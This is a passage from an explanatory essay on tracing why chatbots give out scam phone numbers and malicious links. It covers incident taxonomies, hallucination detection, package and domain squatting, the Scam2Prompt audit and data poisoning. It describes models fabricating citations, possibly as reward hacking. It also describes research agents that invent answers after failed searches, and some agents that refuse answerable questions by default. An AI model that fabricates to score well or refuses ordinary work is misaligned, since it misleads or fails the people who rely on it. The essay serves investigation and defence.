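Many labels in incident reports look like causes but describe results. "False or misleading information", the main label on Rivlin's case in the AI Incident Database, would fit all four causes equally well. Bajaj (2026) makes a similar point in *Evaluation Blindness* about the phrase "the LLM produced wrong output". The wrong output may come from an outdated document in a company's search index, or from a model that its supplier has quietly updated.

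Rivlin's label comes from an MIT list of risk domains, and the database doesn't present it as a finding about cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides AI incident taxonomies into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it did, and puts the MIT list in the second group. Sidhu and colleagues see nothing wrong with a database using several taxonomies at once, since each classifies something different. Problems arise when a reader mistakes a classification of harm for a classification of cause, or the reverse.

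Forms can also require a single cause when an incident has two. Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), allowing one "primary failure mode" for each. In one incident, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The team coded this as a reliability failure. They also noted that no person had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, and they thought that procedure made the incident severe, but their counts don't include it. A coder who applied the same rule to Gaudreau's case would have to choose between the scam number in the search results and the chatbot's false assurance.

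Even the list of parties involved can distort a case. The scammers in the Rivlin case did not deploy an AI system, but the AI Incident Database's page reads as though Google and OpenAI had developed one that was "deployed by" unknown scammers. The page sorts everyone into developers, deployers and people harmed, which leaves no obvious place for someone who put a false phone number on the web. According to its summary, Rivlin also incurred $768 in fraudulent charges after the call, but in the Washington Post's account he agreed to pay that sum during the call.

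### Known and potential causes

The database also hosts a taxonomy for classifying technical causes when outsiders don't know them. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes this taxonomy, called Goals, Methods and Failures. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then uses earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, along with technical knowledge, to infer how this system probably worked. Finally, the annotator infers what probably went wrong.

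The annotator marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only roughly more likely than not. Each label comes with supporting passages and a written explanation, so a later editor can upgrade, downgrade or dispute it. An incident can have several technical causes, and the 41 incidents in the first batch averaged 3.78 each.

In that batch, 51% of the labels were only "potential". That figure includes labels for goals, which are easy to identify. If every goal was "known", about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were "potential". The same labels could be applied to Rivlin's case. "Retrieved a page with a false number" would be "potential" for Google's summary and close to "known" for ChatGPT. "Prompt injection" would need a supporting passage, which nobody has produced.

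With this method, annotators reason partly from how others labelled similar incidents, so an early mistake can spread. If the first ten cases of a chatbot giving out a scam number were labelled hallucinations, the eleventh annotator would start from that label. The taxonomy is also designed for technical failures, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly with incidents in which the technology did what its makers intended. A chatbot that accurately repeats a scam page is a borderline case, since one annotator could call it a failure to check sources and another could find no malfunction.

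Annotators had also applied the taxonomy to only 188 of more than 750 incidents by 2024, and Rivlin's page lists only the MIT scheme. The causal part of that scheme records who caused the risk (a human, an AI or something else), whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release, but not the entry point. If a scammer plants a number intentionally and a model repeats it without intent, a coder who must give one answer on intent has to leave out one of the two or choose "other".

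### How well coders agree

Two people reading the same report don't always choose the same cause. Jiao and colleagues had two coders independently label a random 150 of their incidents, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The coders scored 0.73 on the kind of harm and 0.67 on the failure mode. By convention, only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, so the team treats all its findings about failure modes as provisional. The coders disagreed most over distinctions such as improper versus malicious use, which depends largely on intent. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labelled AI security incidents from existing databases and scored between 0.65 and 0.78, but on only five incidents.

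Coders seem to do better when they have more information. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), the coders used incident records that included the engineers' own discussions, and reached 0.93 on root causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports 0.89 for root causes on a sample of 31 production incidents. These scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because the faults were of a different kind, such as infrastructure failures and bad configurations, and the 0.93 was the best result after several rounds of labelling. Even so, good records probably make some difference.

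Annotators can agree on the wrong label. Bajaj and a second annotator independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on every one. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both annotators recognised these as hallucinations but filed them under safety and compliance because the consequences were legal, so a count of hallucinations based on those labels would miss both cases.

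### Software that reads the news

Language models increasingly assign the labels. The OECD monitor's model writes each entry from three articles, selected partly by how highly their outlets rank in their countries. A popular outlet that copied its explanation can therefore be given more weight than a specialist who examined the pages. The monitor generates the text when it adds the incident and collects related articles for only about four days, so a correction published a week later may never reach the entry.

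The OECD's entries on the scam numbers have no field for the cause. The words "prompt injection attacks" appear where the model explains why the event counts as an incident. The model borrowed wording from the OECD's definition to say that the harm came from the systems' "use and malfunction", and it gave prompt injection in brackets as the reason. The entry doesn't show whether the model took the term from an article or added it to complete the argument.

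*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read each news story and fill in fields for the cause of the event, the people involved, the harm and other details. The system then compares these fields to decide whether two stories describe the same incident. The cause is one of ten text fields it compares, so a disagreement there wouldn't separate two stories by itself, but it does make them look less alike. If one story blames hallucination and another blames poisoning, they are a little more likely to be recorded as two incidents, even though this is when an investigator would most want to compare them.

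Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because models that read the same mistaken article can all repeat its mistake. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on how to classify 6,639 incidents and treated their agreement as a sign of confidence. It also warns that its counts are weaker for harms described in journalistic summaries than for security problems.

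Checks on such tools have also tended not to test whether they identify the right cause. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) ran a version of Claude over the whole AI Incident Database and spot-checked the results. In roughly 20% of incidents, the model's rating of harm severity differed from a person's by one or two points. Mylius traced some of the larger disagreements to sparse or inconsistent reports. He also found that commentary in the reports skewed the model's ratings, so he had it rate severity from a stripped-down list of harms. This remedy is harder to apply to causes, because news stories often mention a cause only in the commentary.

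### Who prefers which explanation

A security company sells protection against attackers, so blaming an attacker suits it better than blaming a chatbot's error. Sophos's account of the wallet theft promotes its monitoring service, and Ask Silver's joint statement recommends its own scam checker. This doesn't make their claims false, and Ask Silver did find scam sites that had harmed shoppers. But once each organisation had an explanation that fitted its products, it had little reason to look for a less dramatic one.

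AI companies differ in which causes they prefer to name. Meta said that its chatbot sometimes gives incorrect information, and so presented Gaudreau's case as an instance of a familiar flaw. Google presented the scam numbers as exceptions, telling the Washington Post that AI Overviews work well for common searches and that it was improving its handling of "rarer queries". OpenAI blamed someone else's web pages when it spoke of "abusive content" at the source. That explanation was convenient for OpenAI, but it is also the best public evidence that ChatGPT had retrieved the cruise number. An investigator should therefore consider what a company could see as well as what it would like people to believe.

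Journalists need something new to report. Fake hotlines had been appearing in Google's results for years, and the Washington Post called Rivlin's experience "an apparent AI twist on a classic scam". A few paragraphs later, it welcomed readers to "the AI scam era". The first description is closer to the evidence, but the second makes a better headline. The later accounts that described Rivlin as an early victim of AI poisoning focused on the AI rather than the classic scam.

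## Evidence that the model made it up

To show that a model made up an answer, an investigator has to show that the false statement had no source. Nobody can prove that directly, but an investigator can check whether the model behaves as if it is guessing, search the places where a source might be, and estimate how likely a guess was to produce a working scam number or website.

### Why models guess in confident prose

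In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces invented answers first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't use patterns to work out a birthday it has never seen. It has still learned what a birthday looks like, so it gives many dates some probability and picks one when it writes.

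Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the model as a judge of statements. They take an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. M is the share of statements this procedure misjudges, and G is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. Then:

G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

V is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and E is the number that are erroneous. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones misjudges nearly half the mix, so nearly all the birthdays it generates will be wrong. The theorem assumes training data without errors, and the errors in real data can only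 make things worse.

The theory also predicts that a model will more often get a fact wrong if it is rare in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model is therefore more likely to invent the phone number of an airline's name-correction desk than the airline's main number. But a wrong number for that desk isn't proof of invention, because a search for it can also hit a data void and return a scam page.

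Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most tests of AI models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

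*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so rewards can change the style of its output but not the need to generate something. The objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more likely.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive account on 12 versions of open-weight models, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. But the rise wasn't concentrated on the questions where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, which contradicted a prediction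 Naboulsi had registered in advance. Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model trained to follow instructions will try to supply a citation when asked for one. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven".

An investigator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either account a model writes an invented detail by the same process as a true one. Confident wording is therefore not evidence that the detail came from a source. Naboulsi's results are still a reason to read the user's question closely, since a request for "the official link" may make an invented link more likely.

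### Asking again and measuring the scatter

If a model is guessing, asking again should often produce a different guess, as it did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and others introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a test for confabulation in their 2024 *Nature* paper. The investigator asks the same question many times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates:

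H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that fall in group k. *HalluScan* (2026) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Call 555-0142" and "The number is 555-0142" count as one answer. Without the grouping, changes in wording would look like uncertainty.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 1.28 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give the maximum of about 2.30.

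Phone numbers need stricter grouping than most answers, so an investigator should group them by the digits themselves. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. Two sentences that differ only in the last four digits of a phone number could easily pass that threshold. For longer answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) tests one claim at a time by generating 25 fresh answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

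The test can't be run on a single saved answer because it always needs several samples from the model, according to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). The paper also notes that scoring an answer with a different model measures the second model's uncertainty. If the company has retired the version that gave the harmful answer, testing another version has the same problem.

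The repeats also need the original context and a suitable temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so even a pure guess scores close to 0. If the model can search again, its answers may vary without any confabulation, because it can fetch different pages and accurately copy a different number from each one.

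Comparing just two answers to the same question can help show whether a model is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four made fewer errors, but they also gave fewer correct answers. Disagreement therefore suggests that the model is uncertain, but one of its answers may still be correct.

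### Why a stable error passes

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and correct ones 0.060. Semantic entropy scored only 0.58 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them consistently.

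The experiment took only five answers per question. If a model gives a rival answer 10% of the time, five samples will miss it 59% of the time. Taking more samples would make a miss less likely, but it wouldn't expose an error that the model repeats every time. Detectors trained on the models' internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92, but outsiders rarely have the access to a commercial chatbot's internals needed to run them.

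A test for confabulation doesn't need to catch learned misconceptions, because in those cases the model is faithfully reproducing what it learned. Inventions that recur are a bigger problem. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) studied software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public index. They took 500 prompts that had led four models to recommend a nonexistent package and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% in none.

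Repeating the questions would make the 39% look like guesses and the 43% look like knowledge. If the model gives a different wrong number for the airline each time, with the same context, it was probably guessing. If the number doesn't change, the model may have learned it, read it in the context, or made up the same number each time.

Investigators can also ask the model whether its answer is real. Spracklen and colleagues tried this with package names, and three of the four models classified the names correctly more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid whether or not they were.

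### Searching for a source and finding none

Investigators can search for the false statement in the context, stored memory and any training text that is open to search. Finding nothing strengthens the case that the model made it up, especially if the search was likely to find a source if one existed.

Suppose invention and copying seem equally likely at first, and the search would find half of all sources. A failed search then makes invention twice as likely as copying, or 67% likely. If the search would find 95% of sources, a failed search makes invention 95% likely. Tools exist for searching public training corpora, but most companies keep their training data private, so outside searches are usually closer to the 50% case. A search can also miss a number that appears with different spacing or only in an image.

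Spracklen and colleagues counted a package name as invented if it was missing from the public index in January 2024. That proves the package didn't exist at the time, but not that the model had no source for the name. They checked whether the models were repeating the names of packages that had since disappeared, but this explained only 133 of the 76,489 Python names counted as invented, or 0.17%. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which the models had probably seen and attached to the wrong language. Ravichander and colleagues also found that some names missing from the index do appear in a model's training data.

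An incomplete reference list makes inventions look more common than they are. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they gave were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% if the study had counted modules that come with Python as invented because they don't appear in the public index.

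Naboulsi used a language model with web search to check whether each cited work existed, but its searches got worse during the study. The model failed to confirm some real works and counted them as fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. A reporter who searches for a phone number a week after an incident can also wrongly conclude that the AI invented it, because the scam page that listed it may already be gone.

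### Could a guess have reached a scammer?

Who answers a wrong phone number can help show whether the model made it up. Suppose, for illustration, that scammers hold 100,000 of a billion dialable numbers. A random guess would reach a scammer one time in 10,000, while a number copied from a live scam page would reach one nearly every time. So if the chatbot's number connects to a scammer, it probably came from a source. The evidence is stronger still if the scammer is pretending to be the airline the user asked about.

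This reasoning needs a correction because people rarely report an invented number that reaches a dead line. Most incident reports involve numbers that reach a scammer, so an investigator has to compare how many of those each cause would produce. Suppose chatbots give out a million invented numbers for every 10,000 they copy from scam pages. If 100 of the invented numbers and all 10,000 of the copied ones reach a scammer, then about 99% of the numbers that reach a scammer were copied.

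The argument's weak point is its assumption that models guess at random. Models have learned the prefixes and patterns of real company phone numbers, so an invented number may be one digit away from the real one. Scammers buy these near misses to catch people who misdial. The table uses only illustrative figures to show how quickly the argument weakens when models tend to invent the same numbers that scammers buy.

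| What the model guesses | Chance that a guess reaches a criminal | Hits from 1,000,000 inventions | Hits from 10,000 copies | Share of hits that had a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dialable number | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| A near miss of the company's number | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 33% |
| A plausible login address | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

Before relying on a hit, an investigator should therefore compare the wrong number with the company's real ones. The investigator should also check when the scammer acquired the line. In the earlier example, Ana's chatbot made up a number and the scammer leased it afterwards, so the hit was not a coincidence, but the chatbot still hadn't taken the number from any source.

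Agreement between separate AI systems is stronger evidence against invention. Google and ChatGPT both gave the number that Alex Rivlin called. Two random guesses would match once in a billion tries, and even two guesses close to the real number would seldom match.

### Package names and login addresses

Web addresses and package names are made of meaningful words, so people and models can arrive at the same one independently. A model asked for a bank's business login page will probably combine the bank's name with "business" or "login", and so will a criminal choosing an address for a fake login page.

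Spracklen and colleagues collected 2.23 million package recommendations from 16 models and found that 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that rates in earlier studies varied with the model, its size and the programming language. Because of this variation, and because all 16 models are now old, the figures are a poor guide to how often any current model invents things.

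The models invented 205,474 different package names. Nearly half of those in Python differed from the closest real name by six or more characters. A criminal couldn't predict most of the invented names by misspelling popular packages. But anyone can find the ones that recur by asking a model the same question several times, and 43% came back every time.

According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli", so he published a harmless package under that name to see what would happen. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, though it's unclear how many of those downloads came from people following a chatbot's advice. If the package had been malicious, an investigator who later found an AI recommending it might easily have concluded that the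 model had copied the recommendation from somewhere.

Login addresses carry a similar risk. For its 2025 report *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models in the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The models gave 131 hostnames, which belonged to 97 domains. The brands owned 64 of those domains, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated legitimate businesses. Netcraft says that the brands didn't control 34% of the hostnames, but that figure is the share of domains (33 of 97). Netcraft did not report that any of the 33 was a phishing site at the time. It also didn't say how many of the inactive domains a brand had once used, so the models may have learned some of them from old pages.

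Netcraft's best-known example probably has a different cause. When somebody asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a fake page at sites[.]google[.]com/view/wells-fargologins/home. Perplexity probably retrieved the link, because the page already existed and a model is unlikely to guess such an awkward address. News stories that report this case alongside the 34% figure mix a retrieved scam with the results of a test that found no scams.

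Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that criminals had registered web addresses that models had already invented. The team gave two small models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and monitored the unregistered addresses they produced. Criminals registered some of these 18 to 51 days later. For example, on 8 March 2026 the models produced an address for a national postal service's online marketplace, one of them even at a temperature of 0.1. A criminal registered it on 31 March for a phishing site.

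The models can't have copied an address from a phishing site that didn't exist yet. But one of the other domains, which imitated a European bank's, had been registered before, so the models might have picked it up from the earlier registration. Unit 42 also wrote its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so its results don't measure how often ordinary users get invented addresses.

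Unit 42 argues that the marketplace criminal and its own system reached the address "via the same mechanism", a language model's prediction, because the criminal built the site with an AI coding assistant. That doesn't show that the assistant suggested the address, which the criminal could have thought of unaided. In another case, a criminal had registered a fake address for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The models may have invented the address independently or learned it from text about the scam. The same doubt applies to the 13,229 known malicious links, 0.61% of the total, that Unit 42 describes as hallucinated.

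A match between a chatbot's link and a live phishing site is therefore weak evidence that the model copied the link. If the chatbot gave out the address before anyone had ever registered it, the model almost certainly made it up. If the address was registered first, the model could have either copied it or made it up.

### When a search fails and the model answers anyway

A chatbot can search for the airline's name-correction desk, find pages that mention no such desk, and still give a phone number for it. Kalai and colleagues' account predicts this, because tests that reward guessing still reward it when a search doesn't find the answer.

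In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in six deep research agents, which plan a task, search the web repeatedly and write a report. They split each agent's visible notes and final report into individual claims and compared these with the pages the agent had retrieved. The share of claims that no retrieved page supported ranged from 9.8% for Perplexity to 15.1% for Grok. For another 7.5% to 21.4% of claims, the agent cited the wrong page even though it had retrieved one that supported the claim.

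Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 tasks because two other agents had done especially badly on them, and designed the other 25 to have no answer, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Their category of "fabrication" is also broader than confabulation, because the model may have learned a claim in training even if it's missing from the retrieved pages. They acknowledge that their method finds where in the process an error arose, but not what caused it inside the model.

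The unanswerable questions are the closest match to a failed search. The team took questions that had answers and changed a detail, such as a date, so that no answer fitted. The right response was to report that there was no answer. Gemini's agent never did so in either of two runs. Grok's did for 8% of the questions, OpenAI's for 28% and Perplexity's for 32%. Qwen's did for 72% and Salesforce's open-source agent for 80%, but both also failed all 25 answerable questions. They seem to have refused by default, whether or not a question had an answer.

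Some runs that ended in a wrong answer contained no earlier error. In those runs, Salesforce's agent usually refused, while the commercial agents often made up an answer at the last step. If the airline chatbot made up its number this way, its logs would contain a search, pages without the number, and then the number. If the number wasn't in the model's training data either, the finding would be confabulation, with the failed search as a contributing factor.

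The invention may also come much earlier. In the agents from Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the work. An agent might invent a name-correction desk in its first notes, search for that desk by name, and later copy the number from its notes into the report. Someone who checked only the last step would see the model accurately repeating text from its context. They would have to read back to the first notes to find that the text had no source.

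## Evidence that the model learned it in training

To test whether a model learned a false phone number in training, an investigator can check when the number first appeared, see whether the model gives it with web search turned off, and in a few cases search the training data. The investigator needs this evidence because nobody can find the number by reading the model's weights.

### The date test

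The date test compares when a piece of content first existed with the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff is January 2026 and a scammer first published the false airline number in March, the model can't have learned the number in its main training. It must have retrieved the number, read it in stored memory or the user's message, learned it in later training, or made up the same digits by coincidence.

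The date test can rule out that the model learned the number in training, but it can't establish that it did. If the scammer published the number in November 2025, the page might have been in the training data, but the developer's crawler may have missed it, or the page may have had too little effect on the model for it to learn the number. The chatbot could also have retrieved the page yesterday.

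Comparing two versions of a model gives stronger evidence. Suppose that, with search turned off, the version trained before the page appeared never gives the number, while the version trained afterwards gives it regularly. The newer version probably learned the number in training, because it is unlikely to invent exactly those digits.

Both dates are easy to get wrong. In the earlier example, Dev's chatbot learned its number from an honest travel guide, and a fraudster took over the line later. An investigator who dated the fraud could place it after the cutoff and wrongly rule out training. The relevant date is when someone first wrote that the number belonged to the airline. The same mistake is possible with web addresses, because a criminal can buy an expired domain that old pages still recommend. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and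 colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that showed how an attacker could buy expired domains listed in public training datasets.

An archived copy shows only that a page existed by a certain date. A page first archived in March may have been online since December. The domain's first registration date is better evidence, as long as the investigator checks for earlier owners.

Anthropic has published two cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that are five months apart, and some models have no published cutoff. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) checked code written by eleven models for scam links. It lists no cutoff for four of the models, and its date for DeepSeek-V3 comes from instructions that a security company extracted from the chatbot.

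The cutoff also covers only the main training data. Developers fine-tune models afterwards, sometimes on newer text. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.6 billion of 4.6 trillion training tokens, or about 0.03%, were used at this later stage. A stray scam page is less likely to be in this small, selected part, but the date test can't rule out that possibility.

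Finally, a company may change a model without changing its name. In September 2025, all 1,377 prompts in a test by Chen and colleagues led GPT-4o to write a malicious address. When they reran the prompts on 21 November, only 689 did. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. But they had picked these prompts because GPT-4o failed on them, so any randomness in its answers would also have lowered the second count. The services that flag malicious addresses may have changed their lists too. An investigator who repeats a question two months after an incident can't assume that the model or its cutoff is still the same, or that a different answer means the model has changed.

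### The Scam2Prompt audit

Scam2Prompt is a large test of whether models reproduce scam addresses without searching the web. The test was prompted by a November 2024 cryptocurrency theft in which ChatGPT had written code containing a scam address.

Chen and colleagues started from two public lists of scam sites, with 187,555 and 119,828 addresses. Most were no longer usable, but 28,570 pages still loaded. The team gave the visible text of these pages to three language models, which wrote 265,114 coding requests that a programmer might make. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, then each wrote a program for nearly every request, producing about 1.06 million programs. The team extracted the web addresses from the programs and counted a program as malicious if any of three detection services flagged one of its addresses.

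On average, 4.24% of the programs from each pairing of a prompt-writing model with a code-writing model contained a malicious address. The rates for the twelve pairings ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%. Across all the programs combined, the rate was 4.15%.

The audit doesn't show how often ordinary programmers get scam addresses, because every prompt was based on a scam page. The prompt writers had to write prompts "most likely to direct a large language model (LLM) to this specific webpage" and include several keywords from the page.

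The team then built a harder test from the 3,150 prompts on which all four models had failed. It took every prompt that didn't contain a known scam address or domain and a random 400 of those that did. Three people removed requests that weren't really coding tasks, which left 1,377. Seven models released in 2025 gave these results:

| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 prompts | Blocked by content filter | Malicious, 637 prompts that all seven completed |
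|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

As Chen and colleagues point out, these are stress-test rates, because the test contains only prompts that four models had already failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes largely from its refusals. On the prompts that every model completed, the difference between the two is not statistically significant.

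All eleven models are now old. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (May 2026) lists results only for models from 2024 and 2025, from an earlier version of the test with 1,559 prompts. There seems to be no published result for a 2026 model.

### Learned, or built from the name?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training datasets at scale. That may be true, but a model could produce many of these addresses without having been trained on the pages. It could take the service's name from the prompt, put "api" in front and add a common ending. If a scammer owns the obvious domain for that name, the guessed address is malicious.

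Many of the prompts name the service. The slides for Chen and colleagues' conference talk include requests to trade through "the HalkBit API", check in for a flight through Skyroutez and fetch market data from Xotanex. None of these requests contains a full web address, but each contains most of what a model would need to guess one.

In the example that Chen and colleagues work through in an appendix, the models' answers look like guesses. The scam page was yomixio[.]com, which offers to disguise the origin of bitcoins. GPT-4o mini turned it into a request for a script that uses "the YoMix.IO API". All four models then wrote addresses on yomix[.]io. Grok Code Fast 1 later gave the same domain and labelled it "Assumed API base URL" in its code. The team notes that this domain differs from the scam page's, but the models didn't need to remember either domain because the prompt already contained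 yomix[.]io.

The agreement between models is also ambiguous. The four original models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the companies having crawled the same public web. But the models had also answered the same prompts, and the names in those prompts could have led them to the same domains. The models agreed much less on full addresses. Only 1,119 were common to all four, while GPT-4o produced 4,713 that no other model did. We would expect this if the prompts supplied the domains and each model made up the rest, but also if the models had learned the domains without learning the full addresses.

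Two other results fit guessing somewhat better. GPT-4o wrote more malicious addresses than Llama 4 Scout with every set of prompts, although its training data stopped in October 2023 and Llama 4 Scout's in August 2024. The scam pages were also still live when the team collected them. Scam sites tend not to last, so many were probably newer than October 2023, and GPT-4o should have produced fewer of them if the models were relying on memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may train on more data, which could outweigh the earlier cutoff.

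The second result is that Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did nearly as badly as the version with 27 billion, although small models usually remember far fewer obscure facts than large ones. About 41% of the small model's programs that contained a web address were malicious, compared with 46% of the large model's.

Chen and colleagues also found that the seven newer models produced 1,853 malicious domains from prompts that mentioned no scam address, and 1,105 of those domains were not on their starting lists. But a model can guess a second domain owned by the same scammer, as may have happened with yomix[.]io. An address that resembles nothing in the prompt would be much better evidence of learning, and the audit doesn't count those separately.

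The team infers that the newly found scam sites had probably evaded detection for more than a year, because the original models' training data stopped by August 2024. This inference works only if the models had learned the addresses in training. If they guessed them, the sites could have opened a week before the test. The audit doesn't report when the domains were registered, which would help because GPT-4o can't have learned in its main training about a domain that nobody had registered by October 2023.

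The paper also doesn't include a control for guessing. The experiments in its appendices vary the randomness of the answers, the size of the model, the wording of the instructions and access to web search, but they keep the services' names. A decisive control would replace each name with an invented one and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Detection services couldn't score the answers, because no scammer owns the invented domains, so researchers would record which addresses the model builds from names that can't have been in its training data.

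Suppose the model gives invented services an ".io" address 10% of the time. If it also chooses ".io" for 10% of the scam services that really use it, it is probably guessing, but if it does so for 60% of them, it has learned something about those services. A second control would use only scam services whose names first appeared after the training cutoff. If the model gave malicious addresses for these just as often, learning would explain little of the original result.

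The closest existing experiment concerns software packages. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, many of which named something that doesn't exist, paired with 91 similar requests that had a solution. When a request contained a correctly spelled but fictional package name, the models wrote code for it 94% of the time. One model described a nonexistent package as a Microsoft product and documented its options. So models readily supply details for a name they can't have learned about. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes the same tendency with web domains. Neither paper shows what share of Scam2Prompt's addresses the models guessed.

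The audit establishes that these models wrote known scam addresses in answer to requests that looked ordinary, but not whether they learned the addresses in training or guessed them. Filtering scam pages out of training data would stop a model from learning their addresses, but not from guessing them. Checking every address before the user sees it, as Chen and colleagues recommend, would work in both cases.

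### Planted, or merely there?

A model can learn a scam address that nobody planted for it. The pages on Chen and colleagues' lists are ordinary scam sites aimed at people, although the researchers sometimes call their finding a "data poisoning issue". Such pages count as bad data rather than poisoning unless there is evidence that their owners were also targeting AI systems.

The answer itself won't show that the model learned it in training. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on misinformation collected from Facebook, and the false claims affected what the models said about the topic. A model learns from a false sentence in the same way whether its author meant to deceive people or models.

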